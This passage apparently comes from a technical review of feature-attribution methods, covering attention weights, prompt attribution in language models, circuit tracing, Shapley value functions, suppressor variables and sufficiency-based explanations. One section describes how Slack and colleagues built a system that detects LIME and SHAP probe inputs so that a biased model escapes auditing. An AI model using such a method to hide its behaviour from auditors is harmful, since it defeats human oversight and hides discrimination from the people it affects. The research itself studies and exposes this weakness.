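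Then they trained a complete model to imitate the original's predictions while moving its attention elsewhere. This worked, although the weights could not move as far as in Jain and Wallace's search without affecting the predictions. Finally, they handed various sets of weights to a simple network that processes each word separately, to see which helped it most:

| Weights given to the simple network | F1, diabetes notes | F1, film reviews |
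|---|---|---|
| Equal for all words | 0.404 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple network itself | 0.699 | 0.888 |
| From the original model | 0.753 | 0.905 |
| From the model trained to differ | 0.503 | 0.700 |

The original weights pick out useful words. But a word can be useful to the simple network even if the original network didn't rely on it, so the table doesn't refute Jain and Wallace. Wiegreffe and Pinter also warn against treating attention as the one faithful account of a prediction.

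*On Explaining with Attention Matrices* (2024) offers a partial solution by removing the part of the weights that doesn't affect the output. In the review, only the combined weight of "dull" and "film" matters, so both the original and the swapped weights reduce to 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4. The resulting weights are unique, but they still belong to hidden states, not words.

Work from 2025 and 2026 mostly asks a more practical question: can attention predict what happens when someone removes part of the text? Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, found that the plain average over heads does so poorly for some models. Their method, AT2, learns a coefficient for each head:

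score of a passage = sum over heads of (head's coefficient × attention from the response to the passage)

AT2 fits its coefficients to the measured effects of removing random parts of 2,000 training texts. This takes about 64,000 runs of the model, but scoring a new text then takes less than half the time of a single run. AT2 performed about as well as methods that need dozens of runs for every text. So attention weights carry information about influence, but interpreting them required removal experiments.

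Attention is not always a good measure of feature importance. For models that write out their reasoning, *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) found that an attention-based method took little compute but scored far below methods that intervene on the text.

### Scoring the parts of a prompt

A classifier has one output to explain, but a language model produces a long series of them. The thing to explain can be the probability of a single token or of a whole response. For a response with tokens y₁, y₂ and so on, the usual quantity is the sum of the log-probabilities:

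F = log p(y₁ | prompt) + log p(y₂ | prompt, y₁) + …

The response stays fixed while the prompt changes. If removing a passage lowers the response's probability from 0.5 to 0.05, F falls by log 10, or about 2.3. The score doesn't show what the model would have written instead.

Holding the response fixed can also hide a passage's influence. A model might work out from a match report that the shortest field goal was 21 yards, then repeat "21" in its final answer. Removing the report hardly affects the second "21", because the number is already in the response. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) therefore also traces influence that passes from the prompt through earlier parts of the response.

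Ways to remove a token include deleting it, blocking all attention to it, as AT2 does, and replacing it with a special marker. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) replaces "green" in "He is a green hand" with a mask marker, arguing that this removes the word's meaning without giving the model unnatural input. That seems optimistic for a model whose training data rarely included such a marker.

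For long prompts, researchers often score sentences or passages instead of tokens. *Context Attribution with Multi-Armed Bandit Optimization* (2025) scores sentences because tokens have far too many possible combinations, while scoring paragraphs can hide which part mattered. The simplest method removes one passage at a time and records the fall in F. Another method removes random sets of passages and fits a linear model to the results, much as LIME does.

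As under the OR rule, removing one passage at a time can give two passages scores close to zero when both contain the answer. A passage can also score low because the model learned the fact in training. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (2026) examines this problem. Cohen-Wang and colleagues distinguish sources that influenced a statement from sources that support it. A reader checking a citation usually wants a supporting source, and a passage with a low removal score can still be one.

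The other difficulty is the amount of computation, since testing each token in a 10,000-token prompt takes 10,000 runs. *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* (Liaw, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) proves that the number of runs can depend only on the accepted error ε, growing roughly as 1/ε regardless of prompt length. Each run takes more computation than usual because it also computes higher derivatives. The proof assumes that the output changes smoothly as tokens fade out and that complicated interactions shrink fast enough. Whether that holds depends on how tokens are faded out, and Liaw and colleagues note that there is no agreed way to do this.

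### DeltaTrace

*DeltaTrace* (Liang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) divides the change in F among all the chosen tokens at once. It runs the model on the original prompt and on a copy that replaces every chosen token with the end-of-text token, then uses a single backward pass to distribute the difference.

Like DeepLIFT, DeltaTrace replaces each slope with the change in a unit's output divided by the change in its input. Attention multiplies weights by vectors, and both can change between the two runs. DeltaTrace splits their joint effect equally, so under the AND rule, income and the guarantor would each get half. The scores add up to the change in F, so a passage's score is the sum of its tokens' scores. A negative score means the token made the response less likely.

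Liang and colleagues compared seven methods of scoring tokens on 1,243 examples with Qwen3-8B. In some tests, they hid facts in a long text, so they knew which sentences the model needed. When the model had to find two values for one key, the tenth of tokens that DeltaTrace scored highest included 78 per cent of the relevant tokens, compared with 58 per cent for the next best method. When the model had to look up eight keys, DeltaTrace's top tenth included only 14 per cent, although that was still the best result.

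They also hid tokens in order of score and tracked how quickly F fell. DeltaTrace did best on 10 of 13 tasks. This is weaker evidence, because the test hid tokens with the same marker that DeltaTrace uses as its reference. Han and colleagues found that such a match favours the method being tested. The test with hidden facts doesn't have this problem. On 16 examples, DeltaTrace took 11.4 seconds in total and used up to 18.8 gigabytes of memory, slightly less of both than FlashTrace, a fast competitor.

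### Attribution among internal features

Token scores leave out the model's internal steps between the prompt and the response. To study these steps, researchers apply the same arithmetic to internal features, which are patterns in a network's activity that they treat as meaningful units. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic did this with a small 18-layer model and with Claude 3.5 Haiku (*Circuit Tracing*, 2025).

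Besides attention, each layer of these models has a block of neurons that processes each token position separately. Ameisen and colleagues trained a second network, called a transcoder, to reproduce the outputs of these blocks using up to 30 million internal features, of which only about 235 are active at a given token in Haiku. They then drew an attribution graph for one prompt, with the active features as nodes. The connection from feature s to feature t has the score

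activation of s × weight from s to t

This is again coefficient times value, so if s has an activation of 4 and the weight is 0.5, s adds 2 to the input of t. The arithmetic is exact because Ameisen and colleagues hold the attention weights and certain scaling factors at their values for that prompt, which makes the connections linear. The scores into a feature therefore add up to its whole input.

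For the prompt "36+59=", Haiku's graph had one path for the last digits and others for the approximate size of the sum. When the researchers tested this by suppressing the features for the final 6, Haiku answered 98 instead of 95. The tens digit stayed the same, which fits the idea of separate paths. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) made it possible to draw such graphs for openly available models, and Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues from five organisations have since replicated and extended the work.

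### When researchers learn the units

Everyone who explains a prompt works with the same tokens, but internal features depend on how the transcoder was trained, so two researchers can draw graphs of the same prompt with different nodes. Ameisen and colleagues found 12 prompts that Haiku completes with "during", but no single feature was active for all of them. Larger transcoders split such concepts more finely. People also have to name the features, and the team at first thought a feature for adding 6 and 9 represented any sum ending in 5.

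*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) measured how much a transcoder's features change between training runs. In a transcoder with about 32,000 features, 9,800 had a close match in another run, and 7,600 of those closely resembled single neurons of the original model. In a transcoder with a million features, only 22,000 had a match.

They argue that neurons, which don't have to be learned separately, are a better basis for such graphs than most researchers think. After a small correction, a model restricted to its most active neurons made predictions closer to the original model's than one using transcoders did. Ameisen and colleagues, who did not use that correction, had found neurons clearly worse. Transcoders do have an advantage for specific concepts. Of the two-word phrases tested, 76 per cent had a transcoder feature that responded to them, while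 almost none had such a neuron.

### How much the graphs leave unexplained

Ameisen and colleagues replaced the small model's neuron blocks with their largest transcoder. The modified model's most likely next token matched the original's for only about half the test prompts, which excluded prompts that were too easy. The error in reproducing the blocks' outputs was about 11.5 per cent for the small model and 21.7 per cent for Haiku.

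An attribution graph corrects for this by adding error nodes, which supply whatever the transcoder missed. The graph then matches the model's output exactly, but only for that one input, as *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) points out. In one example graph, 61 per cent of the influence on the output traced back to the prompt, and the other 39 per cent began at error nodes. The graph scored 0.80 on a measure that gives partial credit, which Ameisen and colleagues call a "completeness score". This score is different from the completeness property of attributions, which these graphs satisfy only because the error nodes make up the difference.

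Making a graph small enough to read reduces its completeness further. For another prompt, the completeness score was 0.87 with 236 nodes and 0.70 in the default version with 55 nodes. Graphs for unusual prompts can be much less informative. When a request for malware was disguised by scrambling its letters and capitals, almost all the nodes on the disguised words were error nodes, so the graph couldn't show what had led to the refusal.

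None of these figures include the attention weights, which are held fixed in the graphs. If a text mentions Aunt Sally and later breaks off after "Aunt", the model continues with "Sally". The graph traces this to the earlier "Sally", but doesn't show that the model attended to that word because "Aunt" came just before it. Ameisen and colleagues found many prompts where this gap makes their graphs "essentially useless".

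## Does a score describe the model or the data?

Suppose having a guarantor gets a high score in an explanation of a bank's loan model. A reader could take this to mean that the model relies on whether an applicant has a guarantor, or that borrowers with guarantors are more likely to repay. Anyone who can run the model can check the first claim by changing that input, but checking the second requires records of who repaid.

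How much a model relies on a feature can differ from how well that feature predicts the outcome. A model may ignore a feature that predicts repayment well because another feature already supplies the same information. It may also rely on a feature that has no relation to repayment.

### A copied feature

A hypothetical lender approves everyone with a steady income (x₁) and ignores whether they have a guarantor (x₂), so f = x₁. In its population, half the people have both features and half have neither, so x₂ always equals x₁. For an applicant with both, the output is 1 and the average output is 1/2, which leaves a difference of 1/2 to divide between the two features.

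The value function v(S) behind the Shapley value can fill in the features outside S in two common ways:

- An interventional value function gives everyone in the population the applicant's values for the known features, leaves their other features alone, and averages the outputs.
- A conditional value function averages the outputs only over people who already share the applicant's values for the known features.

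| Known features | Interventional v | Conditional v |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Income | 1 | 1 |
| Guarantor | 1/2 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

The interventional and conditional values differ when only the guarantor is known. The model ignores guarantors, so giving everyone one leaves the interventional value at 1/2. But everyone who already has a guarantor also has an income, and the lender approves them all, so the conditional value is 1.

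With the interventional values, income adds 1/2 in either order and the guarantor adds nothing, so income scores 1/2 and the guarantor scores 0. With the conditional values, whichever feature becomes known first adds 1/2 and the other adds nothing, so each scores 1/4.

### The case for changing one input at a time

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, use this example to argue for the interventional choice. They start from the premise that a score should measure how much an input affects the algorithm's output. The inputs cause that output, however the features are causally related in the world. They therefore distinguish between a fact about the applicant, such as having a guarantor, and the value someone enters into the model. The two normally match, but a tester can enter a different value.

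Their next premise is that measuring an input's effect means changing it while leaving the other inputs alone. If a tester enters a guarantor for everyone, nobody's income entry changes. The other inputs keep their ordinary distribution, and averaging the model's output over that distribution gives the interventional value function. The conditional value function instead averages over the incomes of people who have a guarantor, so the effect of any difference in income counts toward the guarantor's score. A feature can therefore have a nonzero conditional score even if the model doesn't use it.

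Janzing and colleagues argue that the interventional values, which KernelSHAP uses only as an approximation to the conditional values, are the right quantity. In their view, trying to improve SHAP by estimating the conditional values therefore makes it worse.

Their experiments add little to this argument. They measured how much each kind of score differed from a linear model's coefficient times the feature's deviation from its average. The interventional scores came closer, but for a linear model that formula is the interventional Shapley value, so the test is circular.

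Rozenfeld (2024) objects in *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values* that conditional scores treat correlation as causation. Some versions of the Shapley value credit causes before their effects. If having an income leads people to find a guarantor, these versions give income 1/2 and the guarantor 0. If the guarantor leads to the income, the scores are reversed. Rozenfeld shows that with two features, the conditional scores are the average of these two results, as if each feature caused the other. This is a good reason not to read conditional scores as effects, but a weaker objection to using them only to learn what each feature reveals about the output, since that requires no causal claim.

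### The case for realistic inputs

Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020), in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, object that the interventional value function runs the model on unrealistic inputs. Giving everyone a guarantor creates people with a guarantor and no income, who don't exist in this population. As with shuffling, training doesn't constrain the model's outputs for such cases.

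They also argue that if two models give the same output for every realistic input, they should get the same explanation. Suppose a second lender looks only at guarantors, so f = x₂. The two lenders make the same decision about everyone in the population. The interventional scores are 1/2 and 0 for the original lender but 0 and 1/2 for the second, while the conditional scores are 1/4 and 1/4 for both. Frye and colleagues say conditional scores measure how much a model depends on the information in a feature, rather than on the feature's place in a formula.

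One experiment used generated data for which the correct explanation was known in advance. Each case had 20 features, all noisy readings of the same hidden value, 0 or 1. In 1 per cent of cases, the outliers, the first five features were readings of the opposite value. A model learned to detect the outliers perfectly, so the first five features should have had the highest scores. Interventional scores failed to rank them highest for about a quarter of the outliers when there was little noise, and for two-thirds when there was more. Conditional scores failed far less often. The interventional method mixes features from different cases, which breaks the same correlations that an outlier breaks, so the method itself creates outliers.

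Frye and colleagues also prove that for an ideal model, the conditional value of a set of features S is the true probability of the outcome given those features, so the scores describe how well the features predict the outcome. To test this, they trained a random forest to predict whether people had taken LSD from their use of ten other drugs. They then trained a separate forest for each of the 1,024 sets of features and used the Shapley formula to divide the gains in accuracy among the features. The results agreed with the conditional scores of the original forest. Conditional scores therefore largely describe the data if the model is good, but if it is bad, they describe what the features reveal about its outputs, including its mistakes.

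### Hiding a bias

The two lenders also show how to manipulate an interventional score. Suppose the lender who relies on income wants to hide this. It adds a rule that if an application lists only one of the two features, the model uses the guarantor to decide. No such applicants exist, so no decision changes. But the function is now f = x₂, and the interventional score for income falls from 1/2 to 0.

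Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019) did this with real data in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*. They combined a biased model that decided only by race or sex, a harmless model that ignored both, and a detector that distinguished real cases from the artificial ones that LIME and SHAP create. The combined system used the biased model for real cases and the harmless model for artificial ones.

| Dataset | Feature to hide | Hidden from top place, LIME | Hidden from top place, SHAP | Same decisions as the biased model, SHAP version |
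|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6,172 criminal defendants | Race | 100% | 84% | 91% |
| 1,994 US communities | Race | 100% | 100% | 75% |
| 1,000 German loan applicants | Sex | 91% | 85% | 80% |

These figures are for a harmless rule that used one feature. When the rule used two, the method hid race from SHAP less often, for 67 per cent of the defendants and 71 per cent of the communities. Slack and colleagues attribute this to completeness, which tends to spread the scores over several features when none stands out.

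Hiding the bias from SHAP also meant applying the biased rule to fewer people, because the detector mistakenly sent some real people to the harmless rule. The version built to fool LIME made the same decisions as the biased model in every test case. An auditor who compared its decisions for Black and white defendants would have found the bias without any scores, so the experiment is a better argument against relying on scores alone than against auditing.

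An auditor wants to know how the model treats defendants, but the cases SHAP used don't describe any defendant. The interventional scores could still be defended as accurate, because the combined function does follow the harmless rule on those cases. Janzing and colleagues' premise, that a score should measure an input's effect on the output, doesn't determine which cases to test. If a model's owner can freely choose its behaviour for cases that never occur, the owner can also choose part of the score. A conditional value function avoids this problem to the extent that it uses only realistic cases.

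Frye and colleagues found a similar effect in a network that predicts from census data whether someone earns more than $50,000. They trained it further with a penalty for changing its output when only the entry for sex changed. The retrained network was as accurate as the original and made the same predictions for 98.5 per cent of people. Its interventional score for sex was zero, but its conditional score was similar to the original's.

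The zero is right in one sense here, because changing only the entry for sex presumably has little effect on the new network, which can get much of the same information from other features. Whether the zero is misleading depends on whether the auditor is worried about sex as an input or about how the network treats men and women.

### What realistic inputs cost

Conditional scores don't distinguish a feature the model uses from one that is only correlated with such a feature. In the copied-feature example, both features score 1/4 whether the lender looks only at income, looks only at guarantors, or averages the two.

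Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, show this with a health survey of 25,535 people. They trained a linear model to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist size. When they also scored body mass index, it received a sizeable conditional score even though it was not an input to the model, and the other features' scores fell. They suggest that conditional scores could help find a model's hidden dependence on a protected feature, but note that checking the correlations directly would also work.

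A score for a feature the model ignores is of little use to an applicant who wants a different decision. Chen and colleagues trained a model to predict loan defaults, then reset up to ten of each applicant's highest-scoring features to their averages. Choosing the features by interventional score lowered the predicted risk much more than choosing them by conditional score. This was bound to happen, because in this kind of model the interventional score is the change in the log-odds of default from resetting the feature. But it confirms that the interventional score measures what such an applicant needs to know.

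Their other experiment favoured conditional scores. They used measurements of 1,000 genes from leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of the genes. They then fitted a type of regression that tends to use one gene from a correlated group and leave out the rest. Ranking the genes by conditional score found more of the 40 than ranking them by interventional score, because conditional scoring also gave credit to genes that the regression had left out.

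A conditional value function is also hard to compute. It requires estimating the likely values of the missing features for every set of known ones, which is difficult with many features because hardly any two people match. In the gene experiment, the estimation took six hours on a laptop. Chen and colleagues got a similar benefit in seconds by fitting a regression that spreads its weights over correlated genes and then using interventional scores. Frye and colleagues train a second model to estimate the conditional values. On the drug data, its squared error was 0.0441, close to the best possible error, which they calculated as 0.0436. That check isn't possible on larger datasets, and any errors in the second model carry over into the scores.

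Chen and colleagues conclude that the choice depends on the purpose. They recommend interventional scores to be "true to the model" and conditional scores to be "true to the data". This works well for the loan applicant and the biologist, but is harder to apply to an auditor, who wants to know about the model but only as it behaves towards real people. It makes sense for an auditor to compute both. If a protected feature has an interventional score near zero and a large conditional score, the model may be using a substitute for the feature, or its use of the feature may be hidden.

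### Suppressors

A model can also need a feature that carries no information about the target. Suppose that the target is s, and a measurement x₁ mixes it with an unrelated disturbance d. The other feature, x₂, measures only the disturbance:

x₁ = s + d and x₂ = d

The best model is x₁ − x₂, which equals s exactly. Its weights are 1 and −1, so treating the size of a weight as importance would rank the two features equally, as *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) points out. A feature like x₂, which helps a model only by removing noise from another feature, is called a suppressor.

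Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, give the example of a patient who eats breakfast before a diabetes test. In their simplified formula, blood glucose is 85, plus 0.4 for each gram of carbohydrate eaten, plus 40 if the patient has diabetes, plus noise. Without the noise, a reading of 125 fits both a healthy patient who ate 100 grams and a diabetic patient who ate nothing. Knowing about the breakfast helps a doctor interpret the reading, although the breakfast alone is no evidence for or against diabetes. But conditional Shapley values tend to be negative for a large breakfast, which could lead a reader to think eating one protects against diabetes.

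Switching value functions doesn't solve the problem. Let s and d be independent fair coins worth 0 or 1. When s = 1 and d = 0, x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0, and the output is 1, which is 1/2 above average. The value of x₁ is average, so its interventional score is 0 and x₂ gets the whole 1/2. With the conditional value function, neither feature reveals anything about s by itself here, because x₁ = 1 also fits s = 0 and d = 1. Together they determine s, so each gets 1/4.

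Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023) prove in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* that this problem affects many methods. They analyse a classification task with two features, x₁ and x₂, whose noise is correlated. Only x₁ is related to the target, and x₂ is the suppressor. Gradients, LIME, Integrated Gradients, permutation importance and both kinds of SHAP all give x₂ a nonzero score. In the best model, the size of x₂'s weight relative to x₁'s is the correlation times the ratio of x₁'s noise level to x₂'s. If the correlation is 0.8 and x₁ is three times as noisy as x₂, x₂'s weight is 2.4 times as large as x₁'s.

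### Should an important feature be related to the target?

Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, argue that a method should call a feature important only if the feature is statistically associated with the target. They reason that people use scores to check models against expert knowledge, make discoveries and decide what to change, and that all these uses assume this association. In their example, a disease is related to blood pressure but not to age. Blood pressure depends on age, so a good model may use age to correct the reading. A doctor who sees a high score for age might reject the model as faulty, and a researcher might look for a link between age and the disease.

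Pattern is one method that meets this requirement for linear models. It scores each feature by its covariance with the model's output. The table compares it with the other scores for the copied feature and the suppressor.

| Score for x₁ and x₂ | Copied feature, f = x₁ | Suppressor, f = x₁ − x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Weight in the model | 1 and 0 | 1 and −1 |
| Interventional Shapley value | 1/2 and 0 | 0 and 1/2 |
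| Conditional Shapley value | 1/4 and 1/4 | 1/4 and 1/4 |
| Pattern | 1/4 and 1/4 | 1/4 and 0 |

The pattern gives the suppressor zero, but it gives the copied feature as much as the original. The interventional Shapley value credits the suppressor and gives the copy zero. The conditional Shapley value credits x₂ both as a suppressor and as a copy, so a method that is "true to the data" in Chen and colleagues' sense can still credit a suppressor, which Haufe and colleagues object to.

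One could reply that the model does use x₂. Raising x₂ by 1 lowers the output by 1, and shuffling its values raises the squared error from 0 to 1/2. *A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures* measures a feature's importance by how much worse the model predicts without it, and by that standard x₂ is important. A clinic that stopped recording what patients ate would make worse diagnoses.

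Haufe and colleagues accept that a developer who wants to remove unused inputs needs to know which ones the model uses. But they question what it means to "use" a feature in this example. The model's output is always s, which is independent of x₂, so the output doesn't vary with x₂ across real cases. This matters in hiring, for example, if one group's test results are 10 points too high because of extra coaching. A model that subtracts 10 points for members of that group gives group membership a large weight, but that weight removes an unfair advantage. A model that discriminates against the group could have the same weight, so the score alone doesn't show whether a model discriminates.

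Their demand has a difficulty of its own with features that matter only in combination, such as the two coins whose outcome is 1 when exactly one lands heads. A method that met the demand would have to call both coins unimportant. Martin and Haufe agree that looking at one feature at a time is not enough. (Their own example, the product of two coins worth 0 or 1, is the AND rule, where each coin is in fact associated with the outcome. It works if the coins are worth 1 and −1.)

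The demand therefore seems more useful as a warning to readers than as a definition of importance. It is also unclear how often suppressors cause trouble. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021), which made the demand earlier, says their practical effect is hard to estimate and likely varies between fields. Other factors may matter more in images, since Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) found in *Feature salience* that watermarks received high scores whether or not they were related to the class.

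### Changing an input and changing the world

Neither the model's function nor the associations in the data show what would happen if someone changed a feature in the world. In the suppressor example, raising only the input value for x₂ by 1 lowers the model's output by 1. But if the disturbance rose by 1, x₁ and x₂ would both rise, and the output would stay the same. The target wouldn't change in either case.

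The word "interventional" can mislead because an interventional value function changes only the model's inputs. Suppose a lender's model uses savings but not salary. The interventional score for salary is zero, but an applicant who gets a raise may save more and so get the loan. *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) points out that even explanation methods inspired by causal reasoning often don't account for how changing one feature can change another.

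Changing the model's output also doesn't necessarily change the target. In an example from Haufe and colleagues, a condition causes a symptom, and treating the symptom may lower the predicted risk without affecting the condition.

Some variants of the Shapley value try to account for causes, but they all need causal knowledge that the data can't fully provide:

- Asymmetric Shapley values use only the feature orders in which causes come before their effects. They need at least a partial causal ordering and give up the symmetry axiom. In the copied-feature example, income gets either 1/2 or 0 depending on which feature causes the other, and the data fit both possibilities.
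- Causal Shapley values measure a feature's total effect on the prediction, including its effect through other features. They could credit salary for its effect on savings, but only if someone supplies the information that salary affects savings.
- The cc-Shapley values of Martin and Haufe concern the target instead of the model's output. When they score one feature, they treat the others as set by hand instead of observed. A glucose value that someone has set by hand is no longer evidence about diabetes or breakfast, so the breakfast scores zero. This requires a full causal graph and no hidden common causes.

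Setting the other features by hand can also break completeness. In the coin example, if x₂ causes x₁, the cc-Shapley values are 1/4 for x₁ and 0 for x₂, which add up to only half the difference in output. The method removes the misleading score for breakfast, but a high glucose reading still gets a positive score. In Martin and Haufe's formula, diabetes raises glucose and not the other way round, so lowering the reading wouldn't cure anyone. The score measures evidence of diabetes rather than the effect of a treatment.

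Haufe and colleagues cite a proof by Karimi and colleagues that advice about what to change requires, in general, perfect knowledge of the causal process behind the data. A bank can use its model to tell an applicant that an application with higher savings would have succeeded. But the bank needs an experiment or a defensible causal assumption to tell the applicant that saving more would make repayment more likely.

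## What a score allows one to infer about other inputs

A bank can find out whether an application with higher savings would have succeeded by entering the higher figure and running the model again. An applicant usually can't run the model and has only the scores for the original application. A high score for income doesn't by itself mean that earning more would help, and a score near zero for age doesn't by itself mean that waiting a year would do no harm.

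### Necessary and sufficient features

A feature's value is sufficient for an outcome if it guarantees the outcome whatever values the other features have. It is necessary if changing it alone could change the outcome. For the loan applicant with both features, each feature is sufficient but not necessary under the OR rule, and necessary but not sufficient under the AND rule.

Contribution scores don't always reflect this difference. With the reference (0,0), each feature gets 1/2 under both rules, so the applicant can't tell from the scores whether she would still get the loan if she lost her steady income.

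She would learn this from a counterfactual explanation, which presents an input as similar as possible to the original but with a different output. Under AND, the most similar refused applicant lacks one of the two features, whereas under OR the only refused applicant lacks both.

The Shapley formula starts with information that distinguishes the two rules. Watson, Gultchin and colleagues show in *Local Explanations via Necessity and Sufficiency* that, for a yes/no prediction, the value function v(S) is the probability that the features in S are enough for the outcome when the others vary. With the reference (0,0), v for income alone is 1 under OR and 0 under AND. This difference disappears only when the formula averages over the orders in which features are added.

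Few features of real models are strictly necessary or sufficient, so researchers measure how necessary or sufficient a feature is, and the result depends on the definition they use. In an example from Watson and colleagues, a lender approves 5 of 50 applicants with a degree and 10 of 50 without one. One could measure how necessary a degree is by the share of approved applicants who have one, which is 1/3, or by the share of applicants without one whom the lender refuses, which is 4/5. The second measure makes a degree look important, even though the lender refuses 9/10 of the applicants who have one. Watson and colleagues prefer the first measure.

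*Towards Unifying Feature Attribution and Counterfactual Explanations* (Mothilal, Mahajan and colleagues, 2020) measures a feature's necessity and sufficiency by searching for counterfactuals. Necessity rises with how often the search succeeds when only that feature may change, and sufficiency rises with how often the search fails when that feature must stay fixed.

One study tested the three features that LIME and SHAP ranked highest in 200 test cases. In German credit data with 20 features, changing any one of the three reversed the prediction in fewer than half of the attempts, and often in fewer than 30 per cent. Changing the other 17 features together almost always reversed it. Keeping a top feature fixed made almost no difference, because the search still found a counterfactual by changing other features.

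These results are a good reason not to read a high score as "the decision depended on this", although comparing one feature with 17 is lopsided, and a feature can contribute a lot to a confident prediction without being able to reverse it. Features with higher scores were still generally more necessary, so the rankings carried some information. In a dataset from the lender LendingClub, where one feature, the loan grade, dominates the predictions, changing LIME's top feature was almost always enough to produce a counterfactual.

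### A high score for an irrelevant feature

Some researchers explain predictions with logic instead of scores. In Marques-Silva and Huang (2023), in *Explainability is NOT a Game*, a set S of features is sufficient for the prediction at an input v if

f(x) = f(v) for every input x that has the same values as v for the features in S

The set is minimal if removing any feature breaks this guarantee. The applicant with both features has two minimal sets under OR and one under AND.

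One can also look for the smallest sets of features that could change the prediction if they were free to vary. Under OR, the only such set is income and the guarantor together, and under AND, either one alone is such a set. These sets and the sufficient sets determine each other, because a set is sufficient exactly when it includes at least one feature from every set that could change the prediction.

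Marques-Silva and Huang call a feature relevant to a prediction if it belongs to at least one minimal sufficient set. Their main example is a decision tree with four yes/no features. It outputs 1 only if x₁ = 0 and exactly one of x₂, x₃ and x₄ is 1. For the input (0,0,0,0), the output is 0. Fixing x₂, x₃ and x₄ at 0 guarantees this output whatever x₁ is. These three features form the only minimal sufficient set, so x₁ is irrelevant to this prediction.

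To find the Shapley value of x₁, we assume that all 16 inputs are equally likely. The table shows how learning that x₁ = 0 changes the average output, depending on how many of the other features are already known.

| Other features known to be 0 | Average output before learning x₁ | Average output after | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3/16 | 3/8 | 3/16 |
| One | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| Two | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
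| All three | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When the features are ordered at random, each row is equally likely, so the Shapley value of feature 1 is the average of the last column, 11/64 or about 0.17. Features 2, 3 and 4 each get about −0.12. Feature 1 therefore has the largest score in absolute value, even though it is irrelevant.

Marques-Silva and Huang then checked all 65,534 non-constant functions of four yes/no features. In 62 per cent of them, an irrelevant feature outranked a relevant one for at least one input. In 1.9 per cent, an irrelevant feature ranked first for at least one input. A function is included in these percentages even if only one of its 16 inputs is affected. Across all inputs to all the functions, an irrelevant feature outranked a relevant one for 10 per cent of inputs and ranked first for 0.16 per cent.

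They conclude that Shapley values are a fundamentally flawed way to explain predictions. A defender can reply that the two approaches answer different questions. A minimal sufficient set contains features whose values guarantee the output for this input, whereas a Shapley value averages over inputs in which some features take other values. For many of those inputs, x₁ = 0 does make an output of 1 more likely. The signs of the scores fit this reading. Feature 1 has a positive score because its value made an output of 1 more likely, while the relevant features have negative scores because their values made the actual output of 0 more likely.

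The point about signs doesn't hold in general. In 12 per cent of the functions, Marques-Silva and Huang found an irrelevant feature that outranked a relevant one with the same sign. The point about different questions is stronger, but it implies that a Shapley value doesn't show which features could change without affecting the prediction.

A feature can have a Shapley value of zero even when its value alone guarantees the output. *SHAP scores fail pervasively even when Lipschitz succeeds* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2024) describes a family of models with two yes/no features. One member outputs 1 whenever x₁ = 1. If x₁ = 0, it outputs 3 when x₂ = 1 and −5 when x₂ = 0. At the input (1,1), x₁ = 1 is enough to guarantee the output, yet feature 1 has a Shapley value of 0 and feature 2 has a value of 1. Learning that x₁ = 1 before learning x₂ raises the average output from 0 to 1, while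 learning it after x₂ lowers the average from 2 to 1, and these effects cancel.

Létoffé and colleagues construct models with the same mismatch whose output changes smoothly, and others whose output can't change faster than a fixed rate. So the mismatch doesn't require sudden jumps between a few fixed outputs.

### Scores built from sufficient sets

The same researchers later traced the problem to the value function, and kept the Shapley formula. In Marques-Silva, Huang and Létoffé (2025), in *The Explanation Game*, the average output gives way to a simpler value function:

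v(S) = 1 if S is sufficient for the prediction, and 0 otherwise

A feature now gets credit only when adding it turns an insufficient set into a sufficient one. An irrelevant feature never does this, so it always scores 0. In the four-feature tree, features 2, 3 and 4 score 1/3 each and feature 1 scores 0. In the two-feature example, feature 1 gets the full score of 1.

The new scores still can't distinguish the loan rules. For the applicant with both features, the new value function equals the old one with reference (0,0), so each feature again gets 1/2 under both rules. Only the minimal sufficient sets themselves distinguish the rules.

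Sufficiency is also hard to verify, because it is a claim about every possible input. Marques-Silva and colleagues therefore wrote a program, nuSHAP, that checks it only on a sample of inputs. The program counts a set of features as sufficient if all the sampled inputs that match the explained input on those features get a similar prediction. This makes the scores practical to compute for larger models, but the guarantee covers only the sample. On standard datasets, nuSHAP's rankings had almost nothing in common with SHAP's. Since the two use different value functions, this shows that the choice of value function matters in practice, but it doesn't show which ranking is more useful.

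### Guessing how the output responds to a change

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves a result about every complete and linear attribution method, including SHAP and Integrated Gradients. "Linear" here means that if a model adds up a separate function of each feature, each feature's score depends only on that feature's function.

The theorem concerns a user who wants to know how the output responds when one feature moves by up to some distance δ and the others stay fixed. The user has two hypotheses, for example that the output rises with the feature or that it falls, and chooses between them using only the scores. Let p₀ be the user's lowest chance of being right among all the models that fit the first hypothesis, and p₁ the lowest among those that fit the second. Then

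p₀ + p₁ ≤ 1

Tossing a coin gives 1/2 + 1/2 = 1, so in this worst-case sense the scores can't beat guessing.

The theorem needs two assumptions:

- The feature can vary around its current value, and part of the reference lies outside the range of changes that the user is asking about.
- The class of possible models is rich enough. It must contain functions that follow either hypothesis within that range and consist of straight pieces outside it. Neural networks built from ReLUs satisfy this if they are reasonably large.

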